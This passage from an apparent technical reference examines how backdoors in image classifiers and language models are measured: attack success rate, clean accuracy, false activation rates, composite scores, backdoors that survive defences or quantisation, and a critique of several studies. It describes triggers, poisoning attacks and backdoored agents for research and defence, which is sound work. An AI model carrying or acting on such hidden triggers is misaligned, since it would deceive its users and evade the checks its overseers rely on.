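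Across several attacks and defences, the ASR was close to zero while the coefficient stayed high. Zhu, Liang and Wu concluded that the backdoors were dormant, and supported this by showing that slightly altered triggers could make them work again. The second result matters because a high coefficient alone has another possible explanation. A defended model is a modified copy of the backdoored one, so some of the similarity might be inherited and unrelated to the backdoor. Calculating the coefficient also requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean one, which someone testing a downloaded model won't have.

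In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a behavioural test instead. They took models that a defence had apparently cured and briefly retrained them on data that included a few triggered examples. For two leading defences, the ASR had been very low but rose back to about 82% and 85% on average.

This result alone could just mean that training on triggered examples plants a backdoor. Min and colleagues therefore gave clean models the same brief retraining, and the clean models' ASR stayed low. The cured models relearned the backdoor in a time too short for clean models to learn it, which is good evidence that part of it was still there.

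They also tested an ideal defence, in which the defender knows the real trigger and trains the model to answer correctly when it is present. On one CIFAR-10 network, this cut the average ASR from 99.1% to 1.3%, and it was still only 2.2% after the brief retraining. So a removal can last, at least when the defender knows the trigger, though defenders usually don't. The ASR may also have stayed low partly because the defence had trained the model to ignore that particular trigger, which isn't quite the same as the model never having had the backdoor.

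Min and colleagues' own defence doesn't need the real trigger, and on the same network its average ASR after retraining was 4.6%. Some individual results were weaker than the averages. For example, one of the four attacks recovered to 14% on a larger CIFAR-10 network.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. After brief retraining, the ASR of models treated with three leading defences rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models again resisted. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) extends the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Models treated with earlier defences returned to a high ASR after as few as 50 poisoned examples, and the model treated with the paper's own method did so much more slowly.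 But the paper compares only an undefended model and three defended ones. Without a clean model, it is hard to tell how much of the recovery was the old backdoor returning and how much was a new one forming.

An attacker who can retrain someone else's model could just as well plant a new backdoor, so the retraining test is mainly a diagnostic. Some backdoors return without any change to the weights, which is more worrying. Min and colleagues found that specially altered inputs raised the attack success rate of supposedly cleaned models by 66 percentage points on average.

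### Removing a stand-in

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a known backdoor, train the model to drop it, and hope that this also removes the unknown one. The defender can then measure the attack success rate only for the planted backdoor.

This worked well in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs after they removed the stand-in. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a model that finds documents for an AI agent's searches. In one version of the test, the stand-in's success rate rose to 100% when the defender planted it and fell to 0% when the defender removed it, but the original backdoor persisted. The defence was designed for image classifiers, and the paper leaves open whether a version better suited to search would do better.

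*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on how similar the two backdoors are. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing one backdoor often removed others, including some of a different type. The exceptions were backdoors that made the model continue with a fixed text, which stayed near 100% ASR when the defender removed backdoors of other types. An ASR of zero for the stand-in is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor of unknown type is gone.

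### Looking inside the model

Some researchers check whether the model still reacts to the trigger internally. Huang and colleagues' agents produced a set phrase when they recognised a trigger, so the researchers could score recognition separately from the harmful action. In one variant of the defence, all three models they checked still recognised the stand-in's trigger 100% of the time, although the harmful action had disappeared. This variant explicitly trained the model to announce the trigger and then decline, which makes the result less alarming, but it still shows that a model with an ASR of zero can recognise the trigger every time.

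Another example used a technique that estimates which words each layer pushes the model towards. After the defence, the agent behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words connected with the backdoor still ranked among the top ten in some intermediate layers. Nobody has shown that such traces are enough to bring the behaviour back.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) holds its own removal method to a stricter standard than counting target outputs. In tests on two language models with four billion parameters, it compares the model's internal activity on triggered and untriggered prompts along a "backdoor direction", a pattern of activity associated with the backdoor. After the removal, activity along this direction was indistinguishable between the two kinds of prompt, while the model's usual internal response to harmful requests remained. However, the method alters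 the weights so that they no longer write to a particular direction. If that is the direction plotted, the method itself guarantees some of the similarity. Briefly retraining the repaired model alongside a clean one would be a more independent check.

### Why researchers keep using ASR

ASR is easy to measure and reproduce. Anyone can search 256 replies for a sentence and get the same count. For the head-removal experiment alone, the four-category scoring required a second language model to classify 3,584 replies, as well as the 280 that the researcher labelled by hand. A different judge might have given somewhat different results.

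It also makes large comparisons possible. Zeng and colleagues tested four defences on Llama-3.1-8B against two ways of poisoning the training data. In one, the attacker gives the poisoned examples false labels. In the other, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. Two of the defences cut the average ASR to 17.3% and 15.6% when the labels were false, but left it at around 90% when they were correct. A third left it at 91.7% with false labels and cut it to 30.6% with correct ones. ASR is enough to show that how well these defences work depends on the type of attack. However, the target in these tests was mostly a label, so there were few reworded replies for the scorer to miss.

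Much of the evidence against relying on attack success rate (ASR) also comes from measuring ASR. Min and colleagues measured it again after retraining to show that backdoors had survived. A strict scorer also seldom produces false positives, so its count is best read as a minimum. Reading the replies it didn't count is a quick precaution. In the Llama experiment with 32 heads switched off, there were 89 such replies, and a few minutes of reading would have shown that 58 of them began with some form of "We are sorry".

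### High rates without a working backdoor

The opposite mistake is to take a high ASR as proof of a backdoor, because a damaged model can also have a high ASR. Suppose a faulty conversion to a smaller format makes a CIFAR-10 classifier label every image "aeroplane". If the trigger is a white square and the target is aeroplane, its ASR is 100%. It also labels 100% of the same images "aeroplane" without the square, so the trigger has no effect.

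A trigger can also be so strong that it would work on any model. If a tester pastes a large picture of an aeroplane over a photograph of a car, a classifier with no backdoor may well label the image "aeroplane". Changes too small to notice can have the same effect. When Min and colleagues first searched for inputs that would reactivate a removed backdoor, the inputs they found also fooled a clean model, much as ordinary adversarial examples do. They then penalised inputs that worked on a model without the backdoor, and after that the inputs they found worked only on models that had once been poisoned.

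With language models, both kinds of error can occur in the same experiment. Switching off attention heads in Qwen and Llama left many triggered refusals in place, some in new wording, but it also made both models refuse harmless requests that contained no trigger. Exact matching undercounts the backdoor because it misses the reworded refusals, and counting every refusal on triggered prompts overcounts it unless the tester subtracts the refusal rate on prompts without the trigger.

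## Clean accuracy and what it leaves out

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered inputs that a model answers correctly:

clean accuracy = (number of untriggered inputs with f(x) = y) / (number of untriggered inputs)

It covers every class, including the attacker's target class, which the ASR leaves out. Because some tasks are harder than others, testers usually report how far the model falls short of a reference model on the same inputs:

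clean accuracy drop = reference model's clean accuracy − tested model's clean accuracy

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a platform for comparing attacks and defences on image classifiers, uses the same name for two different drops in clean accuracy. An attack's drop is measured from the clean model to the backdoored one, but a defence's drop is measured from the backdoored model to the repaired one. Suppose the clean model scores 95%, the backdoored model 93% and the repaired model 92%. The defence has a drop of only 1 point, although the repaired model is 3 points worse than the clean one.

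The choice of reference model also matters. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues' clean networks scored 95.37%, 93.84% and 92.44%, depending on the architecture. The best and worst of these differ by 2.9 points, although neither has a backdoor.

### Backdoors that leave accuracy unchanged

An attacker normally trains the model both to give the target answer when the trigger is present and to give the right answer when it isn't. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so it measures only the second behaviour. One attack that Pang and colleagues tested adds a separate module that overrides the network's answer when it detects the trigger. The original network handles everything else, so accuracy falls only if the module mistakes an ordinary input for a triggered one.

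In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) attacked two object detectors using an arrangement of objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, as the trigger. They measured ordinary performance by mAP50, a standard detection score in which a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one closely enough. The largest drop was 0.9 points, from 68.86 to 67.96, and one backdoored detector scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart. On real video, the same attacks had average success rates above 95%.

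A drop in accuracy isn't proof of a backdoor either, because compression, further training or a mistake in preparing the inputs can also cause one. Among poisoned models, a stronger backdoor can come with a smaller drop. Chang and colleagues measured ordinary performance by recall, the share of true relations that appear among the model's top 100 predictions. A clean RelationFormer had a recall of 29.0%. The version whose trigger added only 0.2 percentage points fell to 25.0%, while the version whose trigger added 43.8 points fell only to 27.9%.

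### Rare classes and critical words

Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy on each class, weighted by how common the class is in the test set. If a class makes up 1% of the inputs and the model's accuracy on it falls from 90% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. A backdoor that affects only one rare kind of input can therefore do serious damage there without changing overall accuracy much.

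For this reason, Chang and colleagues report recall separately for the relations their attack targeted, which involve a car. On ordinary pictures with no trigger, an early version of the attack on a model called OvSGTR reduced overall recall from 39.4% to 35.7%, but reduced recall on the targeted relations from 36.8% to 20.9%. With the finished attack, recall on the targeted relations rose to 40.3%. A separate score for the targeted relations can therefore reveal a poorly made backdoor, but it may miss one made more carefully.

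The same problem affects small sets of important words. If a translation model confuses "friend" with "foe", and these words appear in 20 of 10,000 test sentences, getting all 20 wrong lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A separate test set for the words or classes where a mistake would be serious solves this problem if it is large enough. Even 20 correct translations in a row are compatible with an error rate of almost 14%.

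### Answers that change while the total stays level

Accuracy can also stay the same because new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after compression, but 50 answers are newly wrong and 50 are newly right:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
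| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, so the drop is zero, yet 10% of the answers have changed between right and wrong. Some of the 150 questions that stayed wrong may also have a different wrong answer.

In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) call the share of questions that both models get right the correctness agreement, which is 75% here. They prove that if both models have accuracy A, this share can be anywhere between max(0, 2A − 1) and A, which is 60% to 80% when accuracy is 80%. The lower limit follows from the table because only 200 answers were originally wrong, so at most 200 can become right, and at most 200 others can become wrong without lowering accuracy. Up to 40% of the answers could therefore switch between right and wrong with no effect on accuracy.

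Real models change less than that, but still substantially. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with their quantised copies and counted a flip whenever an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Under six quantisation schemes and on seven tests, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. One 8-bit scheme caused hardly any flips. The count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 43% to the number of flips on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Older terms for the phenomenon include "churn" and "negative flips", which *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) attributes to researchers who study retrained models.

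The flips nearly balance, which is surprising because a wrong answer to a four-option question can become right in only one way, while a right answer can become wrong in three. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's best and second-best options. When the gap is small, a little rounding error can swap them. The gap is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. In one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

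For example, suppose the model's accuracy was 60%. Then 3.0% of all questions would go from right to wrong (5.0% of 60%), and another 5.3% would go from one wrong answer to a different answer (13.2% of 40%). If two-fifths of those new answers were right, 2.1% of all questions would go from wrong to right. Accuracy would fall by 0.9 points, although about 5% of answers had switched between right and wrong.

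Whether flips matter depends on how the model is used. Dutta and colleagues describe them as only a warning, and accept that accuracy may be enough if the real task closely resembles the test. But 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama-2-70B that matched the original's MMLU accuracy to within 1% did worse in open-ended conversation. GPT-4, another language model, scored them about 7.1 and 7.0 out of 10, against 7.4 for the original. Some smaller models scored higher after quantisation, which the researchers attributed to noise in the judging. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) cites a more worrying finding by Xu and colleagues that quantisation could destroy a model's safety training while leaving its accuracy effectively unchanged.

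### How many changed answers are normal

Some decisions would flip whatever the tester did. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that converting image models to INT8 changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions where accuracy held up. Rebuilding the INT8 model with a different set of 256 calibration inputs, the examples used to set the rounding steps, changed about as many. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland allow for this kind of noise by counting only the flips beyond those that a restart, a different batch or a different runtime produces. A tester can do something similar by running the source model twice and converting it twice before comparing the source and converted models.

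Significance tests need care here as well. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two models on the same questions, uses the statistic

(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of newly wrong answers and c the number of newly right ones. With 70 newly wrong and 30 newly right, the result is 16, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 50 of each it is zero, and it would still be zero with 200 of each. The test can show that accuracy has changed, but it can't detect changes that cancel out.

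Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities, also measures shifts that don't flip an answer. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study that relates total variation to the flip rate across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. If two options go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the total variation is 0.02 and the answer flips. If they go from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, it is 0.10 and the answer stays the same. Total variation is therefore more useful for a whole test set than for predicting any one answer.

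In a backdoor test, the pattern in the changed answers matters more than their number. Fifty new mistakes spread over many topics and answer options look like rounding error. If 40 of them give the same answer, that answer may be the target behaviour, and if they all concern the same company, the company may be the trigger. The pattern could also come from an ordinary bias of the compression method, so the next step is to compress a reference model the same way and check whether it makes the same mistakes.

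### The false activation rate

A backdoor can also activate when it isn't supposed to. The false activation rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. For a classifier with one target class t, it is

false activation rate = (number of untriggered inputs with y ≠ t and f(x) = t) / (number of untriggered inputs with y ≠ t)

Subtracting the false activation rate from the ASR gives the net effect of a trigger. A report should also list this rate separately, because an attacker wants it low and because a tester who doesn't know the trigger can still notice false activations. At a rate of 0.1%, a system that handles a million ordinary inputs would show the behaviour 1,000 times. As with the ASR, the fair comparison is with the reference model's rate.

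Chang and colleagues introduced their version because overall recall can stay high even when the model wrongly reports the attacker's relation in ordinary pictures. With two variants of their attack on OvSGTR, which was trained to handle relations absent from its training data, overall recall was 17.5% and 18.8%, compared with 19.1% for a clean model. The ASRs were also fairly close, at 53.6% and 59.0%. But the first attacked model reported the attacker's relation for 14.5% of eligible pairs in untriggered pictures, and the second for 0.0%.

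The false trigger rate depends heavily on which untriggered inputs the tester chooses. Zhao and colleagues used a demanding set, video frames in which a person and an umbrella both appeared but not in the trigger arrangement. Average false trigger rates over three videos ranged from 0.47% to 3.92%, depending on the detector and the attack. The 3.92% is the plain average of 0.78%, 0.00% and 10.99%, so one video accounts for nearly all of it. The detector with that 3.92% average had lost only 0.18 points of mAP50. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the false activations occurred in frames where the objects were almost in the trigger arrangement.

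The worst video had 817 untriggered frames, so 10.99% is about 90 frames, or only a second and a half of video at 60 frames a second. If the frames were consecutive, they might be a single incident.

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, uses "false trigger rate" to mean how often an invalid version of the trigger activates the backdoor. This measures how precise the trigger is, while the false activation rate measures how often the backdoor activates without a trigger. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a report should give both if possible.

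### Accuracy on triggered inputs

ASR records how often the model gives the attacker's answer, but not what it does the rest of the time. Accuracy on triggered inputs, which some papers call robust accuracy, is the share that the model still labels correctly:

accuracy on triggered inputs = (number of inputs with y ≠ t and f(τ(x)) = y) / (number of inputs with y ≠ t)

In the earlier example with 9,000 eligible images and an ASR of 40%, the trigger made 3,960 of the 8,100 correct answers wrong. If it corrected none of the original mistakes, 4,140 images (46%) were still classified correctly, and the remaining 14% were given a wrong label other than the target. For a classifier that gives one label per image, these three shares always add up to 100%.

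This measure is most useful after an attempted repair. Suppose two defences both reduce the ASR from 99% to 2%. After the first, the model classifies 88% of triggered images correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 90%. After the second, it classifies only 30% correctly, so the trigger still causes a mistake on most images, though rarely the one the attacker chose. The count of good answers in the Llama experiment served the same purpose for text. The tester again needs the reference model's score on the same triggered inputs.

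When a model gives several outputs for one input, the tester can also check the ones the attacker did not target. Chang and colleagues measured recall on the other relations in triggered pictures. For OvSGTR, recall on relations not seen in training was 17.8% after the full attack, compared with 19.4% for the clean model. The patch therefore reduced recall on the other relations only slightly.

### Reading ASR and clean accuracy together

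Liu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for concentrating on ASR and neglecting ordinary performance and stealth. Their own results show how much the extra numbers help:

| Model and task | Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, sorting text into 14 categories | Phrase | 97.07% | 100% | 0.69% |
| Mistral-7B, sorting text into 14 categories | Two separate words | 97.86% | 100% | 100% |
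| Falcon-7B, spam detection | Two separate words | 52.50% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B, spam detection | Single word | 97.75% | 51.50% | 5.00% |

The models in the top two rows look the same by attack success rate and clean accuracy. Both have a working backdoor, but the second also gave the target answer every time the trigger was invalid. Its trigger was supposed to need two words, one in the instruction and one in the text, but part of the combination was probably enough.

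The Falcon model may hardly be responding to its trigger. The target answer is "legitimate", and the sizes of the test sets suggest that half of the 400 messages were legitimate. A model that always gave that answer would have a clean accuracy of 50% and an ASR of 100%. Falcon's clean accuracy was 52.5%, which means it classified 210 messages correctly. If those included all 200 legitimate ones, it classified only 10 of the 200 spam messages correctly, and its false activation rate was 95%. In that case, the trigger could have added at most 5 points to the ASR.

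The trigger in the last row probably did almost nothing, despite an ASR of 51.5%. Liu and colleagues' formula doesn't exclude messages that were already legitimate, and these made up about half of the total.

Pang and colleagues object even to reporting ASR together with the accuracy drop. They call these simple, "macro-level" metrics because one pair of numbers shows only one trade-off between them. An attacker can often raise the ASR by poisoning more of the training data, though this lowers accuracy somewhat. Pang and colleagues therefore trained models with different amounts of poisoned data and plotted the accuracy drop against the ASR. Researchers draw similar curves for pruning by varying how much of the model they remove.

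On these plots, a curve that stays low and then rises steeply means that the attacker can raise ASR a lot while losing very little accuracy. The curves for all the attacks that Pang and colleagues plotted had this shape. They summarised each curve by the area under it, with a smaller area meaning a better trade-off for the attacker. This holds only if the accuracy drop is on the vertical axis. Swapping the axes would give the same attack a large area, so a report has to state which axis is which.

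The area also doesn't show how high an attack's ASR is, because Pang and colleagues rescaled each attack's results so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1. An attack whose ASR ranged from 10% to 30% could therefore have the same area as one whose ASR ranged from 60% to 100%. The area describes the shape of the trade-off, but readers need the original values to know whether the attack works.

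Attacks are easier to compare at the same clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues approximated this by keeping every attack's accuracy drop below 3 points. With a faint three-by-three-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, attack success rates then ranged from about 10% to 100%. The comparison isn't exact, because one attack might lose almost 3 points and another almost none. A 3-point drop can also be large. The best clean network misclassified 4.63% of images, so it would mean about two-thirds more mistakes.

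They also recorded a model's average confidence in the correct class on ordinary inputs. If this fell from 95% to 60% while every answer stayed right, clean accuracy would not change, but the model would have a much smaller margin before it started giving wrong answers.

### Composite scores

Combining ASR and accuracy into one number makes it easy to rank attacks or defences, but very different models can get the same score. Liu and colleagues rank attacks by a weighted harmonic mean, averaged over models and tasks. For a single result it is

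score = 1 / (0.3 / clean accuracy + 0.7 / ASR)

A spam filter that calls every message legitimate, with a clean accuracy of 50% and an ASR of 100%, scores 76.9%. A model with a clean accuracy of 97% and an ASR of 70% scores slightly lower, at 76.4%, although only the second model needs a trigger. The formula also ignores the false trigger rate. The attack with the two-word trigger ranked second out of eleven, even though invalid triggers often activated it.

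Papers on removing backdoors often use the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (max(0, ASR drop) − max(0, accuracy drop) + 1) / 2

Both drops run from before the defence to after it, as fractions between 0 and 1. A perfect defence against an attack with 100% ASR scores 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Suppose a backdoored model starts with an ASR of 99% and a clean accuracy of 92%:

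| | ASR after | Accuracy after | ASR drop | Accuracy drop | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 1% | 52% | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Defence B | 43% | 92% | 0.56 | 0 | 0.78 |

The ratings are almost equal, but defence A has ruined the model and defence B has left a backdoor that works on 43% of triggered inputs, so neither model is fit to use. The formula lets a one-point drop in ASR offset a one-point drop in accuracy, which few people running a system would accept. A defence that reduced this model to guessing at random among ten classes would lower the ASR by 0.89 and the accuracy by 0.82. It would be rated 0.535, higher than the 0.5 for doing nothing.

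The two max functions also hide some changes. If a defence raised the ASR from 50% to 90% without affecting accuracy, the formula would count the ASR drop as zero and give a rating of 0.5, the same as if the defence had done nothing. Separate limits on ASR and accuracy loss avoid these problems. If the tester required an ASR below 5% and an accuracy drop of no more than 2 points, defence A would fail on accuracy and defence B on ASR.

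## Triggers that survive quantisation

A backdoor planted in a full-precision model without compression in mind usually still works after quantisation. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, and a strong trigger typically gives the target answer a much larger lead than the combined rounding errors can erase.

### Margins before and after rounding

The margin is the target class's score minus the score of its closest rival. In the last layer of a classifier, each class score is a sum of neuron outputs multiplied by weights. If every weight is off by at most half a step, the most that rounding can change the gap between two classes is

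largest change in margin = s × (sum of the absolute neuron outputs)

where s is the step. Half of this comes from each class's weights.

Take a last layer with three neurons and two classes, aeroplane and bird. Neuron C responds only to the trigger.

| Neuron | Output, picture of a bird | Output, same picture with trigger | Weight for aeroplane | Weight for bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.321 | 0.218 |
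| B | 1 | 1 | 0.142 | 0.303 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0.635 | −0.212 |

The largest weight is 0.635, so the step is 0.005 at 8 bits and about 0.0907 at 4 bits, as in the earlier example. Rounding all six weights gives these results:

| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane minus bird, no trigger | −0.058 | −0.065 | +0.091 |
| Largest change that rounding could cause | | 0.010 | 0.181 |
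| Aeroplane minus bird, with trigger | +2.483 | +2.470 | +2.540 |
| Largest change that rounding could cause | | 0.025 | 0.454 |

At 4 bits, the model misclassifies the bird image without the trigger as an aeroplane, but the trigger works as well as before. Coarse rounding can therefore make a model's ordinary answers wrong while leaving its backdoor intact, because the ordinary answers often have narrower margins.

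Rounding in earlier layers also changes the neuron outputs, so the limit for one layer doesn't cover the whole model. Many of the rounding errors cancel, and the actual change is normally far below the worst case. But a tester can't tell from the number of bits whether a trigger will survive, and has to try the trigger on the deployed model.

A backdoor may fail to survive quantisation because its trigger is weak. If neuron C's output were 0.1 instead of 3, aeroplane would win by only 0.027, and 4-bit rounding could shift that margin by up to 0.19. One very large weight can also make the rounding step coarser for all the weights that share that step. If the largest weight were 6.35, the 8-bit step would be 0.05, more than half the size of the 4-bit step in the example. With a language model, a long target text is harder to preserve because every word has to survive. If each of ten words has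 a 95% chance of surviving, and these chances are independent, the whole text survives only 60% of the time.

### Two image classifiers at three precisions

In December 2025, Pandey and Ye, whose white-square attack opened this reference, published the most direct test of whether backdoors survive quantisation. They trained two ResNet-18 classifiers, one on CIFAR-10 and one on the traffic signs of GTSRB, and planted the same backdoor in both. They then measured each model at full 32-bit precision (FP32), INT8 and INT4, and ran five detectors on every version.

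| | FP32 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ASR | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| GTSRB, clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| GTSRB, ASR | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Detections (five detectors, two models) | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

All three detections came from Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that the model will predict after an unusually small change to the input. It flagged both models at FP32, neither at INT8, and only the GTSRB model at INT4. The other four detectors, Activation Clustering, STRIP, Spectral Signatures and Fine-Pruning, missed the backdoor every time.

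Pandey and Ye conclude that INT8 quantisation neutralises all five defences while the backdoor remains fully functional. Their measurements support a much weaker claim, and most of the reasons are not among the limitations they list.

### What the INT8 conversion changed

Pandey and Ye made their INT8 models with PyTorch's quantize_dynamic function. According to PyTorch's *Quantization* documentation, dynamic quantisation covers linear layers but not convolutional ones. ResNet-18 is almost entirely convolutional, with a single linear layer at the end. For ten classes, that layer holds 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights, or about 0.05%.

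The documentation describes PyTorch 2.2, and Pandey and Ye used 2.0, but users report the same behaviour on PyTorch's forum. In *How could I quantize models recursively*, someone applied the function to ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, and set it to convert the convolutional layers, but it converted only the last linear layer. In *Cannot quantize nn.Conv2d with dynamic Quantization*, babak_hss had the same problem with a small test network, and a reply explained that the function supported only linear layers and LSTMs, a type of layer for sequences.

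This is an inference from Pandey and Ye's description and the documentation, since they don't discuss it. If it is right, their INT8 models were the original models with one layer rounded. That would explain why accuracy and ASR both changed by less than a tenth of a point, and it would mean the backdoors were almost certain to survive at INT8. A static conversion, which PyTorch supports for convolutional layers, would have properly tested whether they survive.

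The INT4 simulation rounded the weights in every convolutional and linear layer to 4 bits. The GTSRB model at INT4 is the study's best evidence that a trigger can survive quantisation, because even with all those layers rounded, it lost almost no accuracy and had an ASR of 99.3%.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) provides some separate evidence that backdoors can survive quantisation to 8 bits. It used image classifiers with an ordinary backdoor as the control in an experiment on backdoors that quantisation activates. The control's ASR was above 90% with 8-bit weights.

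### Ten identical trigger sizes

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that makes the model choose that class. It then checks whether any class needs a much smaller one than the rest. On the CIFAR-10 model, Pandey and Ye report these sizes:

| | Class 0 (the real target) | Class 1 | Class 2 | Median of all ten | Median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 215.6 | 296.5 | 275.9 | 282.1 | 15.4 |
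| INT8 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 0.0 |
| INT4 | 222.9 | 284.9 | 189.5 | 246.1 | 33.9 |

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a class from the median. At FP32, class 0 is 66.5 below the median, or 4.3 of these deviations, which exceeds the detector's threshold of 2. Some versions of the method also divide by 1.48, which gives 2.9, still above the threshold. At INT8, all ten classes have the same size, so the calculation is zero divided by zero and the detector can't single out any class.

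Pandey and Ye attribute the identical sizes to rounding, which they think creates plateaus where the search gets stuck. They don't consider a software limitation, which is a more likely explanation. The search needs gradients, which show how a small change to the trigger would affect the model's answer. According to PyTorch's documentation, "only the forward pass is supported for quantized operators", so a quantised layer computes answers but no gradients. The quantised layer in this network is the last one, so every gradient has to pass through it to reach the image.

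Without gradients, only the penalty on large triggers guides the search, and that penalty is the same for every class. If all ten searches start with triggers of the same size, the penalty will shrink them equally, which would explain why the values are identical and so much smaller than at FP32.

The INT4 results also count against the plateau explanation. The rounding there was coarser and covered the whole network, yet the sizes differed between classes and Neural Cleanse still flagged the GTSRB model. The simulation did its arithmetic in 32-bit numbers, so gradients were available. Replacing the quantised last layer with a full-precision layer that holds the same rounded weights, then running the search again, could settle the question. If the sizes then differ between classes, the missing gradients were the cause.

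Even then, the INT8 result would be a useful warning. A scanner that can't run properly on a quantised model should report an error, because a user will read "nothing found" as an all-clear.

### What the detectors had to work with

Three of the other detectors may have failed simply because they had nothing to find. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples within a dataset, and STRIP looks for triggered inputs as they arrive. Pandey and Ye's protocol gives each detector the model and a clean dataset. If their code follows the protocol, these three received no poisoned or triggered examples at any precision. Pandey and Ye instead suggest that the detectors needed more tuning.

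The fall from 2 of 10 to 0 of 10 therefore reflects one detector failing on two models. With two misses in two tests, its true detection rate could still be as high as 78%, by the rule for tests with no successes.

The study also included no clean models. Pandey and Ye define the false positive rate, the share of clean models that a detector wrongly flags, but do not measure it. A detector that flagged every model would have scored two out of two at each precision. Readers cannot interpret Neural Cleanse's three detections without knowing how often it flags a clean ResNet-18 at the same precision.

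Pandey and Ye acknowledge that they tested one attack and one architecture. A white square is an easy trigger for a network to learn, and a fainter or more variable one might have a narrower margin. They recommend scanning a model before quantising it. This is sensible for an ordinary backdoor but would miss one that is inactive until quantisation.

### A high ASR in a ruined model

Pandey and Ye write that the attack success rate stayed above 90% in every configuration, including the CIFAR-10 model at INT4, which labels only 52.7% of ordinary images correctly. A team that checked that model's accuracy would not deploy it, so the survival of its backdoor matters little in practice.

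The 91.0% is also hard to interpret without the false activation rate. The model gets 47.3% of ordinary images wrong, or 4,730 of the 10,000 in the standard test set. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, it would label about 5% of non-aeroplane images as aeroplanes with no trigger present. If every mistake were "aeroplane", the figure would be about 53% (4,730 of 9,000). The trigger's net effect could therefore be anything from about 38 to 86 percentage points.

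Even the lower figure would be a substantial effect, and the result fits the three-neuron example, where ordinary answers failed before the trigger did. It is relevant to how backdoors respond to rounding, but it shouldn't count as another deployable configuration in which the backdoor survived.

### INT4 as a defence for language models

Researchers also test quantisation as a way to remove backdoors, in the hope that rounding the weights will erase the small changes that encode them. Defenders don't need to know the trigger or have clean training data, and many teams quantise their models anyway.

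Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, applied INT4 quantisation to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, used it as a baseline for their own defence. Both used the same five poisoning attacks, and for a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, both started from the same attack success rates. Their results after quantisation were very different:

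| Trigger | ASR before | ASR at INT4, *BackdoorLLM* | ASR at INT4, *CROW* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One made-up word | 94.5% | 97.9% | 46.1% |
| A phrase about a company | 99.0% | 95.4% | 56.9% |
| A phrase giving the year | 54.9% | 43.2% | 12.6% |
| Any one of these three | 89.9% | 93.2% | 50.8% |
| All three together | 82.2% | 77.8% | 31.2% |
| Average | 84.1% | 81.5% | 39.5% |

(*CROW* prints the starting average as 92.09%, but its five figures average 84.09%.)

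*BackdoorLLM* reports that INT4 quantisation barely reduced the ASR, while *CROW* reports that it cut the average ASR by more than half. Both tests used the same number of bits, but they may have used different rounding methods, software, prompts or scoring rules. A scorer that looked for a fixed refusal would also record a lower ASR if quantisation only changed the wording of the refusal. Knowing that a model was quantised to INT4 is therefore not enough to predict whether a backdoor will survive.

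In both sets of results, the backdoor with the lowest starting attack success rate lost the largest share of it, as one would expect if its margins were narrow.

The fall in ASR that *CROW* reports doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model. On MT-bench, where another language model scores the helpfulness of answers out of 10, the average for the five refusal models went from 4.39 to 4.35. This suggests that the models stayed about as useful after quantisation, which is a better result than a low ASR alone.

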